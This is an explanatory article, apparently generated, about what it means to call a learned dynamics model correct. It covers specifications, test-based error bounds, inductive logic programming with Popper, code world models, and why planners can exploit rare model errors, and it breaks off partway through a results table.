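# What "provably correct" means for a model of a world's dynamics learned from data

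## What is a learned dynamics model, and what could it mean to call one correct?

A dynamics model, or transition model, is a function or program that takes the current state of a world and an action and returns the next state. Planning programs use such a model to predict where a sequence of actions would lead before anyone carries it out. The rules of chess or a warehouse simulator are known, so a programmer can write the model by hand. When nobody has written the rules down, a learning program has to infer them from recorded examples, each made up of a state, an action and the state that followed. The result may be a neural network or a short list of logical rules. Such a list is the usual output of inductive logic programming (ILP), a branch of machine learning that searches for rules that explain a set of examples.

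The most ambitious claims are about logical models. Stella and Loguinov (2026), in *Object-Oriented Transition Modeling with Inductive Logic Programming*, trained rule-based models in 8-by-8 grid worlds, tested them in 32-by-32 ones, and reported perfect generalisation. Whether this result justifies calling such a model correct for any number of objects and any world size depends on what "correct" means. People who build these models use both "correct" and "verified" to mean several different things.

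### A small world made of objects

The same two researchers, Stella and Loguinov, described the setting two years earlier in *QORA* (2024), a paper named after their first learning program for such worlds. They treat a state as a set of objects. Each object belongs to a class, such as player or wall, and has attributes, such as position or colour, whose values are lists of whole numbers. The learner isn't given descriptive names, so a wall may appear as "class 0", the player as "class 1", and a position as "attribute 0".

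The environment produces each next state by a rule T, called the true dynamics. If the state is s and the action is a, the next state is s′ = T(s, a), whatever came before. Where chance plays a part, T gives a probability for each possible next state, but the worlds in this section involve no chance. The learner collects triples (s, a, s′) and builds a model M from them, which should return what T returns.

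The running example is a small world, a square grid with columns numbered from 0. Walls fill the whole border, each interior cell is either floor or wall, and one player stands on a floor cell. A state is valid if it meets these conditions, so a state with the player inside a wall or in two places at once is invalid. The action is "right". Under T, the player moves one cell to the right unless a wall occupies that cell, and walls never move.

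The most literal model would be a table with one row for each state. A 5 by 5 world has nine interior cells, so there are 9 places for the player and, for each, 2⁸ ways to fill the remaining cells, which gives 2,304 valid states. A 6 by 6 world has 524,288, and an 8 by 8 world has about 1.24 trillion. Stella and Loguinov likewise put the number of state–action pairs in an 8 by 8 world with doors in the trillions. Besides being too large, such a table gives no prediction for a state missing from it, so a table made for 8 by 8 worlds can't predict anything in a 9 by 9 world.

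### Rules with variables

First-order logic can cover all those cases with one sentence. A predicate is a statement with blanks that becomes true or false once objects fill them. For example, RightOf(X, Y) is true when X is exactly one cell to the right of Y, meaning the position of X minus the position of Y equals (1, 0). Replacing the variables X and Y with particular objects, as in RightOf(wall 16, player 50), gives a ground statement, which is either true or false of those objects.

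Two further signs, the quantifiers, turn predicates into general statements. "There exists", written ∃, means that at least one object fits. "For all", written ∀, means that every object does. With these the behaviour of "right" takes two lines, where P is the player:

```
new position of P  =  pos(P)             if ∃ W ∈ walls: RightOf(W, P)
                      pos(P) + (1, 0)    otherwise
```

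This is a lifted rule, meaning that its variables range over objects and don't name any particular wall. A row of the table is ground, because it records that this player, at (5, 2), with walls at these exact cells, stayed put. The lifted rule applies unchanged whether the world has sixteen walls or five thousand, so a finite program can describe a potentially infinite set of transitions. Stella and Loguinov (2026) give a rule of the same form that their program learned from a maze world, with one test for a wall at offset (1, 0) and two outcomes.

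A rule can apply to worlds of every size and still be wrong at some sizes. Under a faulty variant, the column-six rule, the player stays put if there is a wall to the right or if the player is in column 6. In an 8 by 8 world, column 7 is border, so a player in column 6 always has a wall to the right and the extra clause changes nothing. In smaller worlds, the player can never be in column 6. The column-six rule therefore agrees with T on all 1.24 trillion valid states of the 8 by 8 world and on every smaller world. It first fails at 9 by 9, where a player in column 6 can have open floor to the right.

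Correctness is hard to establish because "M is correct" is a "for all" statement. One counterexample is enough to refute it, but no single example can prove it, as one could for a "there exists" statement.

### Verification needs something to verify against

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that deals with such statements. It uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, a precise account of what the system must do. Testing checks only a sample of a system's runs, whereas a verifier must prove that the specification holds for every run the system's formal model allows (*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, 2026).

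Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, gives an example of this with learned models, though they predict a hazard rather than a next state. The models estimate whether ground will slide sideways after an earthquake liquefies the soil, and were trained on data from 7,291 sites in Christchurch. Kumar wrote four requirements as logical formulas. One requires that, if any two sites differ only in the strength of shaking, the site with stronger shaking must not have a lower predicted risk. An automated solver searched the entire range of inputs for a violation and either produced one or proved that there was none. One model classified 82.5% of sites correctly but violated all four requirements.

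Kumar adds that satisfying the four requirements would not guarantee correctness in all respects. They are partial, and were written by someone who already knew some soil mechanics. A complete specification for a transition model would have to state that M(s, a) = T(s, a) for all valid states s and all actions a. But T is what the learner is trying to find out, so a learner that had this specification would not need to learn.

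Engineers face the same problem outside grid worlds. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a "specification bottleneck", in which verification needs properties to check, but the safety requirements for machines with learned parts are rarely given as complete formal statements. In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025), the properties are clear enough (the system must avoid the unsafe regions and reach the goal), but the function that moves the system from one state to the next is unknown.

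Someone other than the learner may know T. For example, the developer of a benchmark game can use its source code as a reference. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) studies learning with a teacher who knows the answer. The learning game ends only when the teacher confirms the learner's hypothesis, so any learner that finishes has a correct one. A warehouse robot has neither source code for its environment nor a teacher. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) therefore treats verification as continuous calibration of the learned model against the real environment. Its example is a delivery agent whose model predicts that a rarely visited shortcut is safe, because the agent has never seen the forklifts that use it. Such calibration can show a verifier where not to trust the model, but it cannot replace T as a specification.

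### Four claims, from weakest to strongest

With a reference in hand or without one, a statement that M is correct may amount to any of the following.

| Claim | What has to be true | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the data | M(s, a) = s′ for every recorded triple (s, a, s′) | Replaying the record |
| Held-out accuracy | M's average error is small on states from a stated distribution | A large enough sample of fresh states from that distribution |
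| Agreement up to a size | M(s, a) = T(s, a) for every valid state and action up to size N | A reference for T, and a bounded check: exhaustive comparison of all cases up to N |
| Exact correctness | M(s, a) = T(s, a) for every valid state and action, at every size | A reference for T, and a proof, since the cases never run out |

The claims are ordered by how much of the world each covers. The order is a little rough, because a model can have excellent accuracy on held-out data and still contradict a transition in its training data.

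Consistency with the recorded data is the easiest kind of correctness to achieve. *Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games and may not act again while any of its hypotheses contradicts a recorded transition. This requirement rules out many wrong hypotheses, but a table that simply memorised the recorded transitions would also meet it.

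Most machine learning aims for held-out accuracy. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this aim with a stricter one. A statistical learner minimises its expected loss over some distribution of inputs, while an exact learner minimises its largest loss on any input. The two aims coincide only for a learner that does well under every distribution, including one that presents the same difficult state every time. A held-out accuracy figure therefore means little unless we know the distribution. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) uses "verified" for game code, written by a language model, that reproduced every transition in a random sample of play, but one such program still lacked a rule of the game.

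Stella and Loguinov's 32 by 32 worlds also provide held-out evidence, from a second, harder distribution. The column-six rule would fail at this new size, so a model that still predicts correctly there has passed a meaningful test. But the test covers only a sample of the possible states. Even this section's simple grid world, which contains only a player and walls, has a 274-digit number of valid states at 32 by 32.

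A bounded check covers every case up to its limit. For the grid world, comparing M with T on all square worlds up to 6 by 6 means checking 526,625 cases, which a computer can do easily. Pan and colleagues ran this kind of check on one puzzle level to find out whether a proof about their learned model also held for the game. They used all 52,500 transitions among the level's 7,500 configurations, taken from the game's own engine. The column-six rule shows the method's limitation, since it would pass a bounded check at 8 by 8 with no mismatches.

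Exact correctness needs an argument that covers infinitely many cases at once, and such arguments exist. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, trained small network components to decide whether one person is another's ancestor, given a list of who is whose parent. After training on at most 16 statements, they answered every test question correctly on lists of 1,000. Separately, two finite computations on the trained weights proved that all 23 components that had learned the task are right on lists of any length, provided that nobody on the list is their own ancestor and that an accompanying language model's reading of each sentence is taken as given. Correctness could be proved because "ancestor" has a definition to compare the answers with. Stella and Loguinov argue more informally that anyone can inspect their rules and see that they match the true dynamics. This is a fair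 argument for the wall rule, because the learned condition is the same as the true one, and seeing this amounts to a small proof for every size. However, the reader needs to know the true rule to make the comparison.

Some purposes do not require equality. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) distinguishes sound action models, which permit only behaviour that is possible in the real environment, from complete ones, which permit all behaviour that is possible there. If a blocked move counts as unavailable, the column-six rule is sound, because the world permits every step to the right that the rule permits. The rule is not complete in worlds of 9 by 9 or larger.

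### A theorem about the model

A proved theorem about M does not belong on that scale, because it need not involve T. Its proof takes M's rules as premises and derives a consequence from them. For example, the column-six rule implies, for worlds of every size, that a player who starts in column 6 or further left and only moves right will never reach column 7. A proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks each step of a formal proof, would accept this theorem, but it is false in a real 9 by 9 world with an empty row.

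Pan and colleagues encountered this problem in practice. In six runs, their system used Lean to prove a lower bound on the cost of winning a game level. All six proofs were valid for the learned rules, but two of the bounds were wrong for the game because the learned rules left out moves that the lowest-cost wins relied on. A proof of this kind therefore establishes only what follows from the model. Determining whether the model's rules hold in the environment requires evidence from the environment.

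### What finitely many observations leave open

That evidence is always finite, and finitely many observations never entail a universal rule by themselves. This is the problem of induction. Premises entail a conclusion when there is no possible case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. But if a valid state is missing from a record of transitions, the same record could come from a world where the player moves from that state or one where the player stays. If k states are missing and each allows those two outcomes, 2ᵏ different dynamics fit the data equally well. Some states are always missing, because there is always a larger grid.

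If we also assume that no chance is involved and that the effect of "right" depends only on whether a wall occupies the next cell, two observations settle the rule, one with a wall there and one without. Learning programs build in premises of this kind, though usually weaker ones. QORA's search begins with short conditions and combines them into longer ones when that improves prediction, on the assumption that in many environments the correct rules depend on only a little information. That assumption is sensible, but the transitions do not prove it.

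An experiment in Stella and Loguinov's 2024 paper shows two rules tied in this way. They added doors, which block a player of a different colour, and trained QORA on 30,000 observations from worlds in which all the doors had the same colour. In such worlds, "the player's colour differs from the door's" and "the player has this particular colour" are true in exactly the same cases. The model made errors when the researchers moved it to larger worlds with doors of two colours. It returned to zero error within 5,000 further observations there, because the new worlds, unlike the first 30,000 observations, contained cases in which the two rules give different predictions.

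## Why does a perfect test score not show that a model is correct?

The program that Stella and Loguinov trained on doors of a single colour would have kept passing tests in one-colour worlds forever, because no such test could distinguish between the two tied rules. A long run of correct predictions is still evidence, and we can use elementary statistics to work out what it is evidence of.

### What zero errors in N tests can bound

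Suppose a model gives the wrong next state on a fraction p of the cases in some distribution, and a tester draws N cases independently from that distribution. The model gets all N right with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. When p = 3/N, this probability is about e⁻³, or 5%, and it is lower for larger p. A tester who sees no errors in N cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 3/N. For a confidence level of 1 − δ, the bound is ln(1/δ)/N.

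Ten thousand tests without an error thus bound the error rate at about 0.03%. The 8 by 8 grid world has about 1.24 trillion valid states, so if the tester chose uniformly among them, the model could still be wrong on up to about 370 million. Lowering the bound to a single state would take about 3.7 trillion random tests, three times as many as checking every state once.

The same formula gives the chance of missing a rare event. If an event has probability r in each sample, N independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. A test of 10,000 samples misses a 1-in-10,000 event about 37% of the time, and a tester would need about 30,000 samples to reduce that chance to 5%.

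How rare an error is depends on which worlds the tests use. In 9 by 9 worlds, the column-six rule is wrong in 1 valid state out of 14, because the player is in column 6 in a seventh of the states and half of those have open floor to the right. Fifty random tests in 9 by 9 worlds would expose the error more than 97% of the time. If only one test in a thousand used a 9 by 9 world and the rest used smaller ones, 10,000 tests would miss the error about 49% of the time. If every test used an 8 by 8 world, r would be zero and no number of tests would expose the error.

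Including worlds of every size in the test does not solve the problem. No probability distribution can give equal weight to infinitely many sizes, so any test distribution gives very little total weight to the worlds beyond some large size. For any such distribution and any N, a faulty rule like the column-six rule, but with a large enough column number, passes with probability as close to 1 as one likes.

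These formulas also have conditions that are easy to break. The samples must be independent, which successive moves in one game are not. Aguilar Martín therefore counts whole games, so that 40 recorded games give N = 40 however many moves they contain. The tester must also fix the model before drawing the tests, since otherwise a table of memorised transitions would pass. (A PAC guarantee, which covers models that a learner chose to fit its data, has to allow for how many models the learner could have chosen.)

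### Errors over many steps

A planner feeds each predicted state back into the model to predict the next one. If each step is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, then all t steps of a prediction are correct with probability (1 − ε)ᵗ.

| One-step error rate ε | Exact over 10 steps | Exact over 100 steps | Exact over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
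| 0.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

A model that has passed 10,000 tests could still have an error rate of 0.03%, and at that rate about a quarter of its 1,000-step predictions would contain a mistake.

Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, using three small simulated worlds whose rules they knew. One was a software team's backlog of work. When a language model predicted one state after another, it made at least one error in each of 24 twenty-step sequences. In the backlog world, its first error came at step 2.3 on average. The researchers also had a language model write each world's rules as a program, once, from a description. Those programs got all 24 sequences right.

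The formula assumes that errors occur at random, which is a reasonable approximation for a language model but a poor one for a program. A program with a missing rule is wrong every time that rule applies and may be exactly right everywhere else. The error doesn't affect plans that avoid those situations, however long they are, but any plan that reaches one will fail, even if the program's average accuracy is high.

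### What the score counts

A percentage also depends on what the tester counts as a success. *SCRATCHWORLD* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) turns projects in Scratch, a visual programming language, into prediction tests whose answers come from running the project. In one example, the player moves a basket to catch falling apples, and the full state has 496 fields. When the player presses the right arrow with the basket at x = 208, the basket moves to the edge of the stage at 240 and catches an apple, which changes six fields in all. A model that predicts no change matches the other 490 fields and scores 98.8%. A model that has learned "right arrow adds 40" and puts the basket at 248, beyond the edge, also scores 98.8%.

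Predicting "no change" every time scores 91.4% on this measure across the benchmark's synthetic long-sequence tasks. Lin and Zhang prefer a stricter measure that gives credit only for naming a field that changed and computing its new value. On that measure, predicting "no change" scores 0% on one-step tasks where something changes. Seven leading language models scored at most 30.0% on the stricter measure in synthetic projects when they saw only the state, and 0.0% on the changes in real projects. When they also saw the program, the best scored 55.4%.

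Running the project itself is a perfect model and scores 100% on both measures, but the measures differ in how high they score a useless model. The grid world has the same problem, since a model that predicts that nothing ever moves is right about every wall.

### A network that looked perfect

That trap helps explain the results of an experiment by Stella and Loguinov (2024). They trained two neural networks on a world of walls and one player. One was a Neural Physics Engine (NPE), which predicts how an object will change by adding up the effects of all other objects on it, and the other used attention, a mechanism that learns how much weight to give each object. After two million observations of 8 by 8 worlds, both still had an error of about 0.5, on a scale where zero is exact. Stella and Loguinov suggested that the networks may have learned that walls stay put, but not how walls affect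 the player. The error rose sharply when they moved the networks to 16 by 16 worlds without further training.

Stella and Loguinov (2026) tested whether the networks were too small to represent the rule by setting about 400 weights of an NPE by hand. They used their maze domain, which adds goals and a score to the walls and player. They report that the network is exact on every possible transition, and it made no errors in any of their tests. A planner using it found near-optimal plans in levels up to 16 by 16. The right weights therefore existed, but it was still unclear whether training would find them.

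The researchers trained copies of this network from random starting weights in 8 by 8 levels, along with four larger versions. The largest, which was eight times as wide and had extra layers, seemed to become perfect after about 340,000 observations, some 200 times as many as their rule learner needed. Its loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, was zero to the precision they measured. At about 770,000 observations, it made a large error on a new state. Its overall error immediately rose to the level of the other networks and stayed there.

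For some 430,000 observations, nothing in the record suggested a problem. If these had been independent tests of a fixed model, they would have bounded its error rate at about 7 in a million. But the observations came in episodes, so they were not quite independent, and the network was still training. Stella and Loguinov suspect two causes. The weights may have worked well in many cases and badly in others, and even thorough testing may not have revealed this. A small update to such weights may also be enough to spoil the predictions for almost all transitions.

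Testing in larger levels revealed the problem more clearly and much earlier. Throughout training, the networks' errors in 16 by 16 levels were almost always far larger than those of a model that predicts no change. The design of the network may be part of the reason. An NPE adds one term for each other object, and a larger level has many more walls. The extra walls make no difference if a distant wall contributes exactly zero, but if it contributes even a small amount, each one makes the prediction worse. In 8 by 8 levels, weights that make this contribution exactly zero can be hard to distinguish from weights that only make it small.

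These errors affected planning. A planner using the largest network as its model did fairly well on 8 by 8 levels, but on 12 by 12 levels it began to choose plans that were almost as bad as possible. The smallest network never reached zero error at 8 by 8, yet its results were much steadier as the levels grew. Choosing between the two by their 8 by 8 scores would therefore have favored the model that was less reliable on larger levels.

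### The earlier experiment with logic puzzles

The idea of comparing hand-set weights with trained ones came from *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), a study of logical reasoning in BERT, an older language model. Each puzzle in the study lists facts and rules, such as "if smart and cautious, sad", and asks whether a further statement follows. A puzzle's depth is the number of reasoning steps it needs, from 0 to 6. To prove that BERT could solve all these puzzles, the researchers set its weights by hand so that each layer after the first carries out one step of reasoning. This version scored 100%.

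They then trained BERT on random puzzles generated in two ways. In the first, they picked the facts and rules and then worked out which statements were true. In the second, they chose which statements were true and then picked facts and rules that fit. Both methods can produce every puzzle in the space.

When the same method generated the training and test puzzles, accuracy was at least 95.5% at every depth. When the test puzzles came from the other method, accuracy fell as low as 57.3% for models trained on one method and 53.0% for those trained on the other, while random guessing would give 50%. Training on puzzles from both methods fixed this, but a small change to the second method brought accuracy on the deepest puzzles back down to 55.2%.

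Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to statistical patterns that help a network guess the answer. For instance, the answer to a puzzle with more rules is more likely to be "true", because adding rules can make more statements provable but never fewer. This pattern comes from logic itself, so cleaner data would not remove it. A network that relies on such patterns can do very well on one mix of puzzles and badly on another, even though the correct answer to each puzzle stays the same.

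### When someone can compute correctness exactly

Trained networks do not always fail in this way. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, studied worlds in STRIPS, a long-established language for planning problems. A STRIPS state is a set of true statements called atoms. Each action specifies which atoms must be true beforehand, which it makes true and which it makes false. For example, "walk through" might require "door open", which "unlock" makes true and "lock" makes false. The sequence unlock, walk through, lock, walk through is then impossible, because the last action to affect "door open" before the second "walk through" made it false.

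The networks in this study were transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They were trained to predict which actions could come next, using only sequences of actions and labels for which actions were possible. Núñez-Molina and colleagues first designed a transformer with one component for each atom, which finds the most recent action that affected that atom. They proved that this network classifies every sequence correctly, whatever its length, if its weights encode the true lists.

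As with the maze, learning the weights was a separate problem. The specialised network was harder to train and needed more data to generalise reliably. A more ordinary transformer did better when its attention favoured the most recent match. It reached near-perfect accuracy in training and generalised strongly. With the usual attention, transformers failed on sequences much longer than those in training, but a STRIPS model extracted from one trained on shorter sequences still worked on long ones.

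The extracted model is also much easier to check. It consists of finite lists, and two models with matching lists agree on every sequence of actions from every starting state. Anyone who knows the true lists can therefore determine whether the model is correct by comparing lists, without drawing a sample. This guarantee covers sequences of any length, but it does not extend to a world with more doors, because each model has a fixed set of atoms.

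### What developers mean by a verified program

A program can be as easy to read as those lists, and researchers increasingly have language models write transition models as ordinary code. They call the result a code world model and often describe it as verified, by which they usually mean that it passed a test.

OpenWorld, the framework that Schwoebel and colleagues used, accepts a program if it parses, has the required inputs and outputs, and runs on a set of trial states without breaking any stated invariant, a condition that must hold in every reachable state. A second language model may also review the code. Schwoebel and colleagues state that acceptance does not show that the program equals the true dynamics. When a weak language model wrote the programs, all of them passed the checks, although none was right in every branch.

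In the grid world, the natural invariants are that the player has one position and never stands inside a wall. The column-six rule satisfies both at every size, and so does a program in which the player never moves. Invariant checks help catch broken code. In OpenWorld, each check raised accuracy on the researchers' probe questions by 0.24 compared with accepting programs blindly. But these checks leave most of the true dynamics unspecified.

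In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, a language model turns a game's written rules and some recorded play into a Python program, with functions for the next state, the legal moves and the end of the game. The paper uses the word "verifiable", which suits this format because anyone with access to the real game can run the functions and compare the results. How much a comparison establishes depends on which cases it includes. According to Aguilar Martín, developers usually compare the program with a sample of random games, and the language model repairs it until it reproduces every recorded transition.

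### Programs that pass the check and still lose

Aguilar Martín tested this procedure on a small chess-like game with an added rule that the player with more pieces wins if the game reaches 100 moves with both generals alive. The rule decides about half of all games between competent players, but only 2.5% of random games. The probability that a check on 40 random games contains no game decided by the rule is therefore (1 − 0.0253)⁴⁰, or about 36%.

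To measure the effect of the omission, Aguilar Martín compared two hand-written programs that differed only in this rule. A planner used each program as its model and played against a planner with the true rules. The program without the rule agreed with the real game on more than 98% of the states its planner visited. Its win rate, counting a draw as half a win, was 40.4%, compared with 49.5% for the complete program. States where the rule matters are so rare that they barely affect average accuracy, but they often decide the game.

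The same thing happened when a language model wrote the programs from instructions that left the rule out. Nine of 20 programs passed the check with 100% accuracy, and in all nine cases the rule had decided none of the sampled games. These programs won only 34.5% of their games. In the ten cases where the sample included the rule, the check rejected every program.

In *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, Aguilar Martín (2026) found a more extreme version in a world of continuous motion. A cart can roll left to a small reward or right towards a large one, but a wall blocks the way to the right. The model omits the wall and is otherwise exact. Runs with random actions rarely reach the wall, and they reach it less often the further away it is. With the true model, the planner goes left and collects a total reward of 17.77.

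| Position of the wall | Random runs that hit it | Chance that 40 runs all miss it | Planner's reward with the wall missing from its model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0.00002 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% | 0.0004 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 0.94 |

With the faulty model, the planner drives right, hits the wall in every episode, and keeps making the same plan for the rest of the episode. It does this because the model predicts a large reward beyond the wall. A planner searches for the best predicted outcome, so it can choose a plan because an error makes the outcome look too good. Random test runs use actions chosen without regard to predicted reward, so they give a poor estimate of how often the error will matter when the planner uses the model.

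Using a second, independent sample for the final check makes a missed error less likely but does not rule it out. Each sample of 40 runs has a 63% chance of missing a wall at position 8, so both miss it, and the model's error goes undetected, about 40% of the time. Reusing the first 40 runs for the final check would add nothing.

Exact programs are especially prone to errors confined to a small region, and a proof by Aguilar Martín shows why smoother models are less prone to them. Suppose that, in both the model and the true dynamics, the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. If the two differ by η at some point, then for any ε smaller than η, they differ by more than ε everywhere within (η − ε)/(2L) of that point, because the gap between them can shrink by at most 2L per unit of distance. A large error must therefore occupy a region of at least a certain size,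 and random runs have some chance of landing there.

A wall breaks the assumption because the cart's velocity drops to zero at once, so no finite L is large enough. Logical rules with yes-or-no conditions are just as abrupt, so they can be exactly right on one side of a condition and completely wrong on the other. Even for smooth models, the check on the cart gave limited assurance. It could rule out an error as large as the one caused by the missing wall when L was at most 5.77, but this guarantee covered only 1.9% of the misled planner's queries.

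### Questions that a test score does answer

The most definite result a test can give is that a model is wrong. Pan and colleagues tested the rules that their system had learned for three puzzle games on screens it had never seen. For two games, the rules accepted every valid transition. For the third, they accepted between 99.47% and 99.95%, depending on the test set, which proves that the third set of rules is not exactly correct. The researchers also changed the hidden click pattern in one of the first two games, and the rules rejected all 4,031 transitions from the altered versions. An operator can use a test like this to detect that the world no longer behaves as the model predicts.

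A perfect test score does bound the model's average error on the distribution that the tester sampled. If that distribution is ordinary play, the bound is enough for someone who wants to forecast it and can tolerate an occasional mistake. Scores also allow a fair comparison of two models for that purpose, but the ranking may not hold in other kinds of worlds.

When the possible cases are few enough, a bounded check can cover them all, which amounts to a proof. Aguilar Martín took a tic-tac-toe program that had passed a random check, compared it with the real game on all 5,478 reachable states and 16,167 transitions, and found no mismatches in anything a planner would use. In the small games with complete rules that Aguilar Martín studied, programs that passed the random check also showed almost no errors in planned play. Rules that are both rare in random play and important in good play were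 hard to find, and none of the rules Aguilar Martín tried in Connect Four met both conditions.

For planning, the most informative tests come from the states that the planner will query. Suppose the same planner runs twice with the same random choices, once with the true dynamics and once with the learned model. The two runs are identical until the planner queries a case that the model gets wrong. If scores range from 0 to 1, the expected loss from using the learned model therefore cannot exceed the probability that the planner ever queries such a case. The planner also queries states that it simulates but never reaches, so a record of its actual moves can miss some of these cases.

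A few well-chosen tests can expose a fault that thousands of random ones miss. Aguilar Martín built a game called Beacon, in which players have to infer hidden information, and a faulty program for it that lost every game. In a check on 2,000 random games, the program made no errors in 8,156 comparisons. When a competent planner played just one of those games, the program made four errors and failed the check. That planner used the true rules, which a learner in an unfamiliar world does not have. Such a learner can instead let its own planner act and compare each prediction with what happens. In the cart world, the first drive to the right would have revealed the wall.

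## How does inductive logic programming learn rules that fit any number of objects?

A learner that checks its predictions as it acts will collect useful cases, but it still has to turn them into rules. Inductive logic programming does this by searching through programs made of variables and conditions until it finds one that reproduces the recorded cases. Whether that program is also correct for other cases depends on which programs the learner could have returned and how it chose among them.

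### From a transition to a logic problem

An ILP learner is given background knowledge, meaning facts and definitions it can assume, and two sets of examples, positive and negative. The rules it learns, combined with the background knowledge, must entail every positive example and no negative example.

*Inductive general game playing* (Cropper, Evans and Law, 2019) puts recorded play into this form. Facts about the state before a move become background, and facts about the state after it become positive examples. Every other statement of the same kind becomes a negative example, under the closed-world assumption that anything not listed in the record is false. In an 8 by 8 grid world, one move to the right gives one positive example for the player's new position and 63 negative ones.

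The wall rule is easiest to write as a rule about when the player is stuck. As a logic program it takes one line, where ":-" means "if" and the commas mean "and":

```
blocked(P) :- player(P), wall(W), right_of(W, P).
```

A line like this is called a clause, and each statement in it is a literal. This clause has four literals. If the background contains player(50), wall(16) and right_of(16, 50), the clause entails blocked(50).

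The hypothesis space is the set of programs the learner can write. In the ILP system Popper, the user lists the predicates that may appear before and after the "if", and every argument must be a variable. No program in that space can contain a constant such as wall 16, so every rule Popper learns is lifted. For the same reason, the column-six rule is outside the space unless the background knowledge includes a predicate such as in_column_6.

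Some true rules need particular numbers, such as a rule that a game ends at step 31. *Learning programs with magic values* (2022) describes a version of Popper that can find such constants, and one of its game tasks involves 31 of them. Allowing constants lets the learner express more true rules, but it also brings rules like the column-six rule back into the hypothesis space.

### How Popper searches

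Even a small space of programs is far too large to test one program at a time. A problem might have one target predicate and four background predicates, all with two arguments, and allow three variables. There are then 1 × 3² = 9 ways to write the part before the "if" and 4 × 3² = 36 possible conditions. With one to three conditions per clause, that makes 9 × (36 + 630 + 7,140) = 70,254 possible clauses, and about 2.5 billion programs of one or two clauses.

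*Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) introduced Popper, a system that searches such a space. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by refuting hypotheses. The system repeatedly generates a program that obeys all the constraints collected so far, trying shorter programs first, and runs it on every example. If the program fails, the system derives new constraints that rule out other programs bound to fail for the same reason.

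The constraints work because, in a program without "not", adding a condition to a clause can only reduce what the program entails, and adding a clause can only increase it. So if a program fails to entail a positive example, every more specific version also fails to entail it, and if a program entails a negative example, every more general version does too. Popper identifies these versions by their form. One clause is more general than another if, after renaming or merging its variables, all its literals also appear in the other.

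Cropper and Morel illustrate the cycle with nine candidate programs for "B is the last element of list A". The positive examples are the true statements that the last letter of "laura" is a and that of "penelope" is e. The negative examples are the false statements that the last letter of "emma" is m and that of "james" is e.

| Program that Popper tests | Result | Effect on the nine candidates |
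|---|---|---|
| B is the first letter | Entails neither positive example | Removes this program and three others |
| B is the second letter | Entails the negative example about "emma" | Removes this program and two others |
| B is the first letter of the reversed list | Fits all four examples | Popper returns it and leaves one candidate untested |

One of the programs removed in the top row contained the first-letter clause alongside another clause, and was not a more specific version of the failed program. Since the first-letter clause entails no positive example, it would contribute nothing there, and a shorter program could omit it.

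This argument fails for recursive programs, in which one clause can use the results of another. A clause that covers only one-letter lists entails neither positive example in the table. But combined with a second clause, which defines the last letter of a longer list as the last letter of that list without its first element, it is correct for every non-empty list. Popper therefore applies this kind of pruning only to programs in which no clause depends on another.

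### What the theorems guarantee

Cropper and Morel show that, in a space with fixed limits on variables, conditions and clauses, any program Popper returns fits all the examples. If the space contains a program that fits, Popper returns one with the fewest literals of any that fit. The returned program fits because Popper tests it on every example before returning it. The rest follows because no constraint removes a smallest program that fits. A search that ends without a program proves that no program within the limits fits the data.

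These guarantees assume that every program in the space finishes running. No procedure can decide for all logic programs whether a statement follows, so in practice Popper stops each test at a time limit. The guarantees then hold only if every program that fits the examples finishes within that limit. Rules that only combine facts about a finite list of objects, such as the one for blocked(P), always finish. The examples must also be free of errors, because the 2020 version of Popper has to fit all of them. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) mentions later variants that learn from noisy data.

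None of the theorems covers cases outside the examples. Suppose the background for the last-letter task also defined "vowel" and "occurs more than once in the list". Then another short program could define B as the last element of A if B is a vowel that occurs more than once in A. This program would entail both positive examples, since "laura" has two a's and "penelope" has three e's, and neither negative example, since m is not a vowel and "james" has only one e. It has three literals, the same number as the correct program, so Popper could return either without violating any theorem.

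*CRAFT* (2026), a study of rule learning for robots, reports that Popper's choice between equally good programs depends on Python's hash seed, an arbitrary number that Python uses to organise its data. Two runs on identical data can therefore return different rules.

Preferring the smallest program can also lead to the wrong one. If the background did not define "reverse", the correct program would have to be recursive, and Cropper and Morel's version has seven literals. Popper would stop at three literals and return the vowel rule or another wrong program of the same size. Adding the positive example that the last letter of "james" is s would refute the vowel rule. Popper's program is therefore guaranteed to be the smallest only in a vocabulary that somebody chose, and a short program in that vocabulary need not be a simple description of the world.

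### Why exact rules used to be rare

A year before Popper appeared, Cropper, Evans and Law measured how often ILP systems found exact rules. Their benchmark used 50 games, including checkers, Sudoku and Sokoban, from a competition for general game-playing programs. For each game, they recorded 1,000 episodes of random play, with up to 100 steps each. The systems had to learn how to determine the next state, the legal moves, the rewards and when the game ends, with 30 minutes for each target predicate.

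Cropper and colleagues counted a task as perfectly solved if the learned program made no errors on the test data. They also reported balanced accuracy, the average of the program's accuracies on positive and negative examples. The table compares four ILP systems with two simple baselines.

| Method | All tasks solved perfectly | Next-state tasks solved perfectly | Balanced accuracy on next-state tasks |
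|---|---|---|---|
| Predict that nothing changes | 4% | 0% | 80% |
| Copy the five most similar recorded states | 19% | 0% | 86% |
| Aleph | 18% | 4% | 59% |
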